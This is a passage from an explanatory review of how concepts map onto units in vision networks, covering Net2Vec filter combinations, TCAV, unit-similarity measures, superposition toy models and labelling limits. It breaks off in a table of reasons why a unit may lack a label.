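Fong and Vedaldi built Net2Vec to measure how much better a fitted combination of filters performs than the best single filter. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and with the Broden concepts. They tested segmentation, which means locating a concept within a picture, on 682 concepts with pixel labels. They tested classification, which means deciding only whether a picture contains the concept, on 1,189 concepts.

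The segmentation test starts like Network Dissection, by using each filter *k*'s own cut-off *T*ₖ to turn its map into a grid of ones (on) and zeros (off). Net2Vec then gives each filter a weight *w*ₖ, adds up the weighted grids, and passes the sum through a sigmoid function:

*M*(*x*; *w*) = σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ · [*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ]), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *A*ₖ(*x*) is filter *k*'s activation map on image *x*, and the square bracket is 1 where the filter is on and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns zero into 0.5. The final mask keeps every position above 0.5, so thresholding the sum at zero would give the same mask. The sigmoid is there because training needs an output that changes smoothly with the weights.

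In the dog example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1. The formula has no constant term, so a position where every filter is off never counts as dog. A and B alone also cannot express "dog only where both are on". Their weights can add up to a positive number only if at least one is positive, and a position where only that filter is on would then count as dog too.

To find the weights for "dog", Fong and Vedaldi ran 30 passes over the training pictures that contain dogs, adjusting the weights each time to reduce the error at each pixel. If dogs fill 10% of the picture, an empty mask is 90% correct, so the error gives more weight to the pixels of small concepts. In this case, a dog pixel counts for 0.9 and any other pixel for 0.1. They then measured the dataset-wide IoU of the finished weights on validation pictures not used in training. They also chose the best single filter on the training pictures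 and scored it on the validation pictures.

The classification test averages each filter's activations over the whole picture without applying the cut-off. It then takes a weighted sum of the averages, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid. Training uses equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept.

To see how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights, kept the top *F* and trained new weights for those filters. Ranking by absolute size means the top *F* can include a filter like C. Retraining is necessary because the best weight for one filter depends on which others are present. In the classification test, the single filter is the case *F* = 1. Choosing it this way slightly favours the combination, since the filter with the largest weight among all 256 isn't necessarily the one that does best alone.

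### What the combinations gained

The percentages below show for how many concepts the fitted combination did at least as well as the single filter, ties included.

| Layer of AlexNet | Segmentation test | Classification test |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combinations of filters also did better than single filters on average. The improvement was as much as fourfold for colours, even though colours seem like an easy case for single filters.

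Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline in the segmentation column to scarce training data and tiny objects, not to single filters catching up in deeper layers. Most of the concepts on which the combination did worse than a single filter either had few training pictures, mostly between 10 and 100, or were objects that filled less than 1% of the picture on average. Objects that small are especially hard to mark on the coarse maps of deep layers. The classification column shows no such decline. Of the 133 classification failures in conv5, 103 were concepts with 20 or fewer positive examples, which isn't much data for fitting 256 weights.

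The best single filters for "dog" and "train" also missed many pictures entirely, with an IoU of zero, often because no position passed the filter's cut-off. Dataset-wide IoU partly hides these misses. When Fong and Vedaldi lined up "dog" and "airplane" pictures from the lowest non-zero score to the highest, the combination's masks looked sensible almost from the start, while the single filter's masks did so only near the top. A filter that detects only some types of dog would behave this way.

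Segmentation scores peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the classification test, scenes needed about 15 filters and most other categories levelled off by 50. These numbers depend on how well the training went as well as on how many filters encode each concept. Scores for parts and materials fell after the peak, although a perfect fit could have given the extra filters zero weight. Colours may need 128 filters because conv5 retains little information about colour. Colours were the main exception to the rule that concepts become easier to read in deeper layers.

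The idea of counting filters goes back to Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014). In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, they looked for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that each respond to one very specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. They required a grandmother cell for cats to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. Among the 256 filters in an AlexNet's conv5 layer, they found filters close to this standard for only a few of 20 object classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat.

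They then trained classifiers on the top-ranked filters, as Net2Vec later did. One filter was enough to reach half of the full performance on "person", and two were enough for "dog". Reaching 90% took 15 filters for "person", 30 for "dog" and 100 for "cow". So a concept can have one or two very good units, but classifying it accurately can still require many others. This might explain why people who study the best units and people who study the whole layer form such different views of the same network.

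A unit can also be shared between concepts. In Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation test, about 15% of the 64 filters in conv1 were each the best filter for 20 or more concepts. If the 682 concepts had been assigned to filters at random, fewer than 1% of the filters would have had that many. In most layers, a substantial share of filters were not the best for any concept.

Agrawal and colleagues found less sharing. They compared the 50 most useful conv5 filters for each pair of classes and found little overlap, although related classes shared more. They took this as further evidence for a distributed code, but low overlap also fits a layer in which each class has its own group of units, so a concept can use many units without sharing them with other concepts.

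Combining units raised segmentation scores by the largest factor in networks trained without labels. Fong and Vedaldi tested five such self-supervised AlexNets, including one trained by tracking objects in video and one trained with sound. Their scores rose five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained on labels. This fits the idea that training on named classes makes networks more likely to represent a concept in a single unit. But ratios exaggerate gains from low starting scores. A rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is fivefold, while the larger rise from 0.10 to 0.30 is only threefold.

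### Where the two views meet

Filters that match a concept well alone also tend to have large weights in the combination for that concept, which would not be expected if concepts were spread evenly over a layer. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi correlated the filters' own IoU scores with their weights. The correlation was significant for 47% of concepts in conv1 and 82% in conv5. A single-unit label therefore often identifies a filter that contributes substantially to the combination.

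The link is weaker than it looks from those percentages. With 256 filters, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at the level they used. They also set all negative weights to zero before computing the correlation. In the dog example, C's weight of −1 would become 0, which matches its IoU of 0. The correlation therefore reflects only the positive weights, which belong to units that support a concept.

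### How much a better fit proves

A fitted combination has 256 adjustable weights and can match any single filter by setting the other 255 weights to zero. A perfectly fitted combination therefore scores at least as well as a single filter on the training pictures. Scoring on new pictures guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage, so higher scores for combinations are weak evidence on their own. The size of the gains and the number of filters that produce them are more informative.

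The comparison also can't be used to tell whether a network's own axes are special. Let *f* be the list of average activations in the classification test, *w* the fitted weights and *Q* a rotation of the layer. Applying the rotated weights *Qw* to the rotated activations *Qf* gives the same sum, since (*Qw*)ᵀ(*Qf*) = *w*ᵀ*f*. The combination therefore does equally well on any set of axes, while the rotation results suggest that the best single channel would do worse on rotated axes. So Fong and Vedaldi's finding that fitted directions match concepts better than single channels do is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that single channels match them better than random directions do.

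It can also be unclear whether the network or the fitted reader is recognising the concept. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, describe an extreme case. If a network passed a picture of a dog through unchanged, a powerful enough reader would still find the dog in the output, even though the network had contributed nothing. This is one reason to use only weighted sums, which are too simple to do much recognising of their own.

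Even a weighted sum of units can fail to isolate a concept. In the segmentation test, "dog" pictures supply both the dog pixels and the other pixels, so the weights only have to separate dogs from their usual surroundings, and rarely from cats. This probably helps explain why the weights for "dog" and "cat" were so similar (cosine similarity 0.81, where 1 means the same direction). In the classification test, which does include pictures without dogs, the concepts nearest to "dog" were "muzzle" and "paw".

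Schwalbe and colleagues tested this weakness on more than 50 concepts and seven networks, including transformers. They cut objects out of pictures, pasted them onto other scenes and checked whether Net2Vec-style weights could still find them. To avoid pasting a fox into a scene that already had one, they skipped any scene for which a separate classifier ranked "fox" among its top five predictions. The fitted weights frequently depended on the background, and some did worse on road scenes, which would matter for a car's vision system that has to detect animals.

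Schwalbe and colleagues also fitted the weights on pictures with random backgrounds, which removed at least some of the dependence on background. That dependence was therefore caused partly by the original example pictures. Any that remains may come from the network itself.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran into a related problem with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the other classic method based on combinations. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on, say, striped pictures from its activations on random ones. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, *v*, stands for "striped". TCAV then computes how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*:

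*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations on picture *x*, *h* is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and ∇*h* is the gradient of that score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. But any set of pictures produces some direction, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept if its average result doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

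Unlike Net2Vec, TCAV measures how a concept affects the network's output. Net2Vec's weights show that a layer contains information about "dog", but later layers might not use it.

### Units that look alike

Neither Net2Vec nor TCAV shows what each unit in a combination detects. Two units with large weights for "dog" could detect the same thing, different breeds, or different body parts, such as the head and the flank. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by measuring how similar units are, but the results depend on what they compare.

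Dreyer and colleagues compare the pictures that activate units most. For each unit, their method SemanticLens takes the top pictures (30 were enough in their ImageNet tests), crops them to the relevant part and runs the crops through a model such as CLIP. This turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists represents the unit. The similarity of two units is the cosine similarity of their averages. The redundancy of a layer with *m* units is

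redundancy = (1/*m*) Σₖ max over *j* ≠ *k* of similarity(*k*, *j*),

which is the average similarity between each unit and its closest counterpart. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, units 1 and 3 of 0.2, and units 2 and 3 of 0.3. The highest values for the three units are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so the redundancy is 0.7.

In tests with paid participants, the similarity scores agreed fairly well with human judgement, with correlations above 0.74. Larger and wider networks such as ResNet-101 were more redundant. However, Dreyer and colleagues warn that units with similar meanings needn't have the same function. A unit for zebra stripes and a unit for boarfish stripes are similar according to CLIP, but one can't replace the other in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

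Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compare activation maps instead. For each channel, they collect reference pictures that activate it strongly. To compare two channels, they compute the cosine similarity between their maps on the first channel's reference pictures, then on the second's, and average the two results. A value of 1 means the channels are active in the same places and in the same proportions, and 0 means they are never active together.

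In a VGG-16, this measure put four channels (numbers 7, 94, 357 and 446) into one cluster. All of them are on for buttons and keys, and it would be natural to merge them into one "button" unit. Achtibat and colleagues then asked what each channel contributes to particular answers. Their method starts with the network's score for a class and works backwards, layer by layer, sharing the score out in proportion to what each unit put in:

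*R*(*i* ← *j*) = (*z*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* adds to unit *j* in the next layer, *z*ⱼ is the total that *j* receives, and *R*ⱼ is the share of the score already assigned to *j*. If one channel adds 3 to *j* and another adds −1, then *z*ⱼ = 2. If *R*ⱼ is also 2, the first channel's share is 3 and the second's is −1, so a channel's share can be negative.

For pictures of remote controls, channels 7 and 94, which respond most to round buttons, had positive shares, while channel 357, which responds most to the layout of a keyboard, had a negative one. For laptops the signs were reversed. Channel 446 mattered little for either class but a lot for "typewriter keyboard". So although the four channels are active in much the same places, the network uses the small differences between them to choose between classes, and merging the channels would discard those differences.

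This is a real case of what unit C does in the dog example, but Achtibat and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often lookalikes have opposite roles. The shares also depend on the rule used to divide up the score.

Together, the measures can separate cases that share the label "dog". Duplicates should have similar pictures, overlapping maps and the same sign for the same classes. A terrier unit and a greyhound unit should have similar pictures but rarely be on together, and they should support different breeds. A head unit and a flank unit should often be on in the same picture, at neighbouring positions, and support the same breeds. If we know only that a layer has a hundred dog units, we can tell almost nothing about which of these cases it contains.

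### Vision transformers

Net2Vec, TCAV and the grandmother-cell experiments all used convolutional networks from the early and middle 2010s, but their central idea is still in use. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, builds its explanations on directions that represent concepts. But the usefulness of directions in newer networks doesn't show that single units are inadequate there.

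Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on a transformer in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Their dictionary has 32,000 directions, with only 8 active for each image patch, and accounts for more than 88% of the variation in the activations. The directions combine many of the 768 numbers that DINOv2 produces for each patch.

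There are two reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong support for distributed codes. First, the 768 numbers are a block's output, which the ReLU argument for single units doesn't cover. Second, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary direction to be an average of real activations, which keeps the dictionary stable when they retrain it. Real activations normally involve many of the 768 numbers at once, and so do their averages, so some of the spread probably comes from the method.

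Fel and colleagues found dictionary directions, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, that are active everywhere in a picture except on a particular object. Classifiers trained on DINOv2's output rely on these directions to recognise that object. An "Elsewhere" direction for rabbits would have an IoU of about zero with "rabbit", so a search for rabbit detectors would miss it. Fel and colleagues also found pairs of directions that point opposite ways, which they interpret as the two ends of one scale. A direction in their dictionary can't have a negative value, so a property with two ends needs two directions.

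SemanticLens gives a less direct comparison. Dreyer and colleagues found that units in vision transformers were generally harder to interpret than units in ResNets, as one would expect if transformers spread concepts over more units. But they couldn't crop pictures for transformers with the method they used for convolutional networks, so they used enlarged activation maps instead, and worse crops could explain part of the gap. Units that each mix several unrelated concepts would also be hard to interpret, whether or not each concept is spread over several units.

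A more direct test would follow Net2Vec and compare the best single MLP neuron in DINOv2 or CLIP with a fitted combination of neurons on held-out pictures. It would also help to vary the training, because the number of units a concept needs doesn't depend only on the concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows this for sparse autoencoders, using 15 concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews. In ReLU autoencoders, the best match for 13 of the 15 concepts was a group of several neurons. The study also tested Top-K autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest neurons active. When matches from both types were considered, the best match for 12 of the 15 concepts was a single Top-K neuron.

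## The case that units mix more features than there are units

Net2Vec found that some concepts use several filters and some filters serve several concepts. Superposition, the third view of the mismatch, explains both findings by the same cause. In this view, the network has a definite set of features, but more of them than a layer has units, so their directions overlap.

The claim that a layer represents more features than it has units is stronger than the claim that it spreads each feature over several units. A layer of 256 units could spread 50 features over all its units and still keep their directions at right angles, so that none interfered with another. With more than 256 features, some directions have to overlap.

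### A network with made-up features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to show how units could mix more features than there are units. The input is a list *x* of *n* numbers rather than an image, and each number stands for one feature, such as a floppy ear. Each number is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high *S* makes the features sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. This is a reasonable assumption for vision, since most positions in a photograph don't contain a dog's head.

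The network squeezes the *n* features into a hidden layer of *m* units, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild the input:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of the weight matrix *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*. The list *b* holds one adjustable constant per feature. Training minimises the weighted squared error Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)², where *I*ᵢ is the importance that Elhage and colleagues assign to feature *i*.

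Before the ReLU and the constant, the rebuilt value of feature *i* is

|*W*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ, summed over all *j* other than *i*.

The first part is the feature itself. The rest is interference, which is zero only if the other features present lie at right angles to *W*ᵢ. Representing an extra feature reduces the error on that feature but adds interference to others. Without the ReLU, the reduction never outweighs the added interference, so the best network represents only the *m* most important features.

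### Three features in two units

The ReLU changes the balance, as an example with three equally important features and two units shows. Place the features 120 degrees apart:

*W*₁ = (1, 0), *W*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *W*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and every pair has the same overlap, −1/2. For the first two directions, the overlap is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2, and for the last two it is 1/4 − 3/4. The first unit has a non-zero weight for all three features, and features 2 and 3 each use both units.

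With *b* set to zero, the network rebuilds four possible inputs like this:

| Input | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is present, all the interference is negative and falls on the absent features. The ReLU sets it to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. If two are present, the ReLU still clears the absent one, but it can't remove the interference between the two present features. Both come out at half strength in the second row, and the weaker one disappears in the third.

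*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue, and shows that some of this loss comes from the readout. When at most two colours are present, the two hidden values fit only one mixture, so a better readout could recover it. When all three are present, the hidden values no longer identify the mixture. For example, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the hidden values (1/3, 0).

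So the arrangement helps only if features are rarely present together. If each of the three features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present together in 2.8% of inputs. Giving two features a unit each and dropping the third would miss the third feature in 10% of inputs.

Elhage and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

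The directions that the trained networks gave to features also depended on which features occurred together. Two features tended to be at right angles if they always occurred together, and in opposite directions if they never did. If vision networks behave similarly, mixed units should tend to combine features that rarely appear in the same image.

### A hidden layer with and without special axes

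The triangle can have any orientation. Rotating all three directions by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Feature 1, which used only the first unit, now uses both, while feature 3 now uses only the second. The output is still the same for every input, because a rotation *Q* cancels out: (*QW*)ᵀ(*QW*) = *W*ᵀ*W*. This hidden layer therefore has no special axes, so its individual units have no particular meaning.

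The basic model shows how features can share a layer, but it can't explain why some units respond to a single concept. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet and found that real channels don't behave as this model predicts.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*). They used ten features of decreasing importance and five units. Because these networks were hard to train, the researchers trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and examined the best one.

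| How often each feature is present | Units with one feature | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| About 20% to 50% | 3 | 2, sharing three features |
| 15% | 2 | 3, sharing five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, sharing six features |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5, sharing eight features |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5, with a pair of units for each feature |

The middle rows contain both clean and mixed units, as vision networks seem to, and the clean units carry the most important features. In the last row, a pair of units encodes each feature. Five units form ten pairs, enough for all ten features.

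Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this variant. The hidden ReLU doesn't help rebuild the input, so training produces networks that bypass it, for example by using constants that keep every unit positive. They therefore tried a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. A solution without mixing takes two units per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 units have room for 20 features. With 100 features in the input, the units stayed unmixed when features were common. When each feature was present 3% of the time, a few units were highly mixed and carried the less important features. At 0.1%, all the units were highly mixed.

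Many units in this experiment had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, and the mixing appeared only at lower activation levels. A vision unit like this could appear to respond to a single feature in any test that uses only its strongest activations, including Network Dissection.

### Capacity as a budget

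Why do some features get a unit's worth of space while others share or get nothing? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, answer this with a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The sum includes feature *i* itself. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of units. Two features pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. Capacity always lies between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed the number of units.

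Training then resembles dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. The best allocation gives capacity to whichever feature reduces the error most, until a little more would reduce the error equally for every feature. The exceptions are very important features, which reach the maximum of 1 while more capacity would still help, and very unimportant ones, which get none because even a little capacity would reduce the error more elsewhere.

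Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. The weight *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their kurtosis *k*, the average of *x*⁴, measures how much they consist of rare large values. For *k* above 3, the best capacity is

*C*ᵢ = ((*k* − 1)/(*k* − 3)) · *v*ᵢ/λ − 2/(*k* − 3), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

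where λ is the value of extra capacity at the point where the budget runs out. Take two units, a kurtosis of 11 and four features with importance 2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula becomes 1.25*v*ᵢ/λ − 0.25, and λ = 1 makes the capacities add up to 2. The first feature gets a full dimension, the middle two get half each, and the last gets nothing.

Sparse features have high kurtosis. When kurtosis is 3 (the value for a bell curve) or lower, the network never shares units among features. It fully represents the most important features and drops the others. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' experiments, which used different networks and tasks. Dravid and colleagues later based their theory of Rosetta neurons on a similar limit on how much a network can represent.

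Capacity is measured in dimensions, though, and a dimension need not match a single unit. Rotating the layer leaves every *C*ᵢ unchanged, so a feature with a capacity of 1 can still be spread over many units. Scherlis and colleagues note that a rotation alone can produce mixed units, but leave that case aside.

### How many features can a layer hold?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues approach this with frame theory, which studies sets of more vectors than dimensions, and compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. For *n* directions of length 1 in a layer of *d* units, the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

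√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))).

With three directions and two units, this gives √(1/4) = 1/2, so the triangle reaches the minimum. For the 1,197 Broden concepts in the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the minimum is about 0.055. In principle, large layers can therefore hold many extra features with little overlap between any two of them.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are present. To make the problem tractable, Ivanitskiy and colleagues let each feature be either 0 or 1 and ask only whether the readout identifies which features are present. The readout in the second row of the table above meets this standard, because only the two features that were present come out positive.

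A rough calculation gives the number of features that can be present at once. If all overlaps are about 1/√*d* in size, then *k* present features can raise the reading for an absent feature to as much as *k*/√*d* and lower the reading for a present one to about 1 − *k*/√*d*. In this worst case, where every overlap does harm, a single cut-off can separate present features from absent ones only if *k* is below about √*d*/2, which is 8 for 256 units. In a typical set of features, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so more can be present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that evenly spread directions allow any set of up to the order of √*d* features, and that random sets can be larger, up to the order of *d*/log *n*.

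These theorems concern what a good choice of *W* makes possible, and they don't establish that training an image classifier leads to one. They also use directions with negative coordinates, but no unit can be negative after a ReLU. The triangle, for example, could not exist in AlexNet's channels after their ReLU. Features there would need another arrangement, such as the pairs of units in Elhage and colleagues' variant.

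### Mixing by accident

Mixing may not require a shortage of units. Lecomte and colleagues argue that mixing can result from the random weights a network starts with. According to the summary of their finding in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of language models, the starting weights can place a neuron near several concepts at once even when the network has enough capacity, and training may then strengthen the neuron's response to all of them.

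Features could end up sharing units by chance even in a layer with twice as many units as features. Suppose each of 50 features is assigned at random to one of 100 units. Each of the 1,225 pairs of features then has a 1-in-100 chance of sharing a unit, so about 12 pairs would share one on average. Real training isn't this random, because separating features that share a unit reduces interference, but it may not separate all of them.

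If mixing is an accident, retraining the network from a different starting point should change which features share a unit, and a better training method could remove the mixing without widening the layer or giving up any features. If the cause is a shortage of units, separating the features would require one or the other. The same features should also tend to share units when researchers retrain the network, because the groupings depend partly on which features occur together in the data.

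Zhou and Klindt's results for latents on a sphere are another reason to doubt that units always mix features because there are too few units. Their networks had mixed units even though they recovered all the latents up to a linear mixture, which requires a layer to have at least as many units as latents.

### Mixed units in vision networks

Mixed units became a practical problem for the "Circuits" programme, which Olah and colleagues launched in 2020 to explain vision networks as features connected by understandable algorithms. The programme relied on reading the weights between units, and a weight means little if either unit stands for several things. Olah and colleagues reported units that respond to unrelated things, and later papers on superposition regularly cite them for this. Many early units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, seemed clean, including curve detectors. But we can't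 estimate how common clean or mixed units are from a collection of striking examples.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure mixing across whole layers. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored the channels in its last two groups of layers, called layer3 and layer4. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned each patch into a list of numbers with CLIP, and sorted the patches into between two and five clusters. They then computed three scores:

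- *S* measures how well separated the clusters are.
- *Q* measures how closely the clusters follow the class labels of the pictures.
- *D* measures how clearly one text description fits each cluster better than the next-best description does.

To allow for chance, they compared each score with 20 randomised versions and converted the difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The polysemanticity index is the product of the three numbers. A channel at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125, and the index is high only if all three numbers are high.

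The top patches for one high-scoring channel in layer4 were split roughly evenly between column-like vertical structures and foliage. A channel that responded consistently to dog faces scored lower. Scores were generally higher in layer4 than in layer3, and most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters. In layer4, a randomly chosen channel had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomised one. Gupta and Kumar set no cut-off above which a channel counts as mixed, so neither this figure nor any other in their study gives the share of mixed channels.

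The design also makes it hard to derive one. A channel that responds only to dogs could score well on *Q* if its clusters follow breeds, which are separate classes. It could also score well on *D*, since the formula doesn't require clusters to have different descriptions. The higher scores in layer4 might therefore partly reflect that deeper channels follow the class labels more closely. Gupta and Kumar attribute them to more efficient packing of concepts, as in superposition.

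To correct *S* for chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the patches' lists of numbers together, which they say destroys the clusters. But a rotation preserves every distance, so the clusters should survive. It is unclear how *S* could then separate real channels from rotated ones perfectly, as they report.

They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the most activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. This confirms that the difference between the clusters matters to the channel. But if the channel responds strongly to both patterns, a patch from either cluster should activate it strongly. Perhaps the patch from the other cluster lowered the activation because it didn't fit the surrounding picture.

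The rankings were not very stable either. The ranking from 40 patches correlated only about 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and changing the text model gave a correlation of about 0.21 for *D*. The index may help find channels worth a closer look, but it is weak evidence about how much mixing there is. Since it uses only the top 50 patches, it would also miss units that mix features at lower activations, as many units did in the absolute-value experiment.

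### Does a mixed unit imply superposition?

Even a perfect count of mixed units would not show whether a network uses superposition, because superposition implies mixed units but units can also be mixed without it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, and say that superposition "remains a hypothesis". They add that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so success with those methods isn't proof of it either. Both points apply equally to vision networks.

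Some units only look mixed, and Fong and Vedaldi's torso filter could be one of them. If the torsos of sheep, horses and cows all produce the same visual pattern, the network has one feature and one unit for it, and the three labels come from the vocabulary. A unit for cat faces and the fronts of cars, Gupta and Kumar's example of unrelated features, is harder to explain this way, though both are roughly symmetrical, with two round shapes side by side.

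Researchers could check for a shared cause by making pictures that contain the suspected pattern without any of the named objects. If the torso filter responds just as strongly to a torso-shaped sack of grain, it probably detects the shape. If it responds to sheep, horses and cows but not to shapes in between, separate features become more plausible.

A deeper difficulty is that superposition is a claim about the number of features, and nobody knows how to count the features of a real network. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem in their toy models because they decide in advance that there are, say, ten features, feed each one in as a separate number and train the network to rebuild all ten. They can therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of these networks. The experiments show that a network with more features than units can learn to overlap them, but they can't show that a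 network trained on photographs has such a list of features.

The answer also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues' preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Under this definition, the torso filter could be a case of superposition after all. If larger networks reliably had separate units for sheep torsos and cow torsos, the smaller network would be mixing two features, but if they kept a single torso unit, there would be only one feature.

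Artificial pictures would allow a more direct test. Researchers could render scenes from a known number of independent properties, train networks on a task that requires all of them, and vary the width of one layer. If mixing comes from a shortage of units, it should largely disappear once the layer has more units than properties. Accidental mixing should become rarer as the layer widens, but some should remain even when there are more units than properties. A unit that matches several labels because they share a visual pattern should keep matching them at any width, unless the task rewards telling them apart.

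## The case that labels create part of the mismatch

The fourth view is that much of the mismatch comes from limits in the vocabulary, the probe images and the scoring rule. For example, a labelling method can only give a unit a word on its list. If the list has no entry for rails, a unit that responds to vertical rails, whether on a cot, a bus or a fire escape, gets no label even though it has a clear concept. A word can also be too coarse, so that a terrier unit and a greyhound unit both get the label "dog" and look like duplicates.

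### How many filters match nothing

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked people to name what filters responded to instead of using a fixed list of labels. They studied the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to detect objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, an annotator looked at the ten pictures of that class that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. If the highlighted regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten pictures, the annotator typed a name for it.

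On average across the classes, 7% of the filters responded systematically to a part, such as a wheel, 3% to background, such as grass, and 10% to something else, often a colour or a piece of a part. The annotators found nothing identifiable for 78% of the filters.

That last figure is a share of judgements rather than of filters, because the annotators judged each filter separately for every class. A filter for bird beaks would count as a failure for cars, buses and all the other classes. Even if every filter had a clear concept in exactly three of the 16 classes, 81% of the judgements would be "nothing". The share of filters that match nothing in any class could be anywhere from zero to 78%.

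Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also used two methods to count the parts the filters had learned, and got very different results. The first used PASCAL-Part, a collection of pictures in which people had marked 105 kinds of part. Combinations of filters detected 34 of these reasonably well. In the second count, the annotators recognised 59 of the 105, plus 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't list, such as the hub and spokes of a bicycle and the neck and shoulder of a bottle. These unlisted parts made up a third of the 88 that people recognised.

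Part of the gap between 34 and 59 exists because the first count used a stricter test. It covered every picture, penalised false alarms and required accurate positions, whereas the annotators saw only a filter's ten strongest pictures per class. But some of the disagreement is only about words. The annotators did not report ten parts that passed the stricter test. Four of these were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred names like "back" and "belly".

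### Five reasons for a missing label

A unit can lack a label for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different test.

| Possible reason | Test |
|---|---|
| The list has no word for what the unit detects | Have people name what its top pictures share, then score the new word on fresh pictures |
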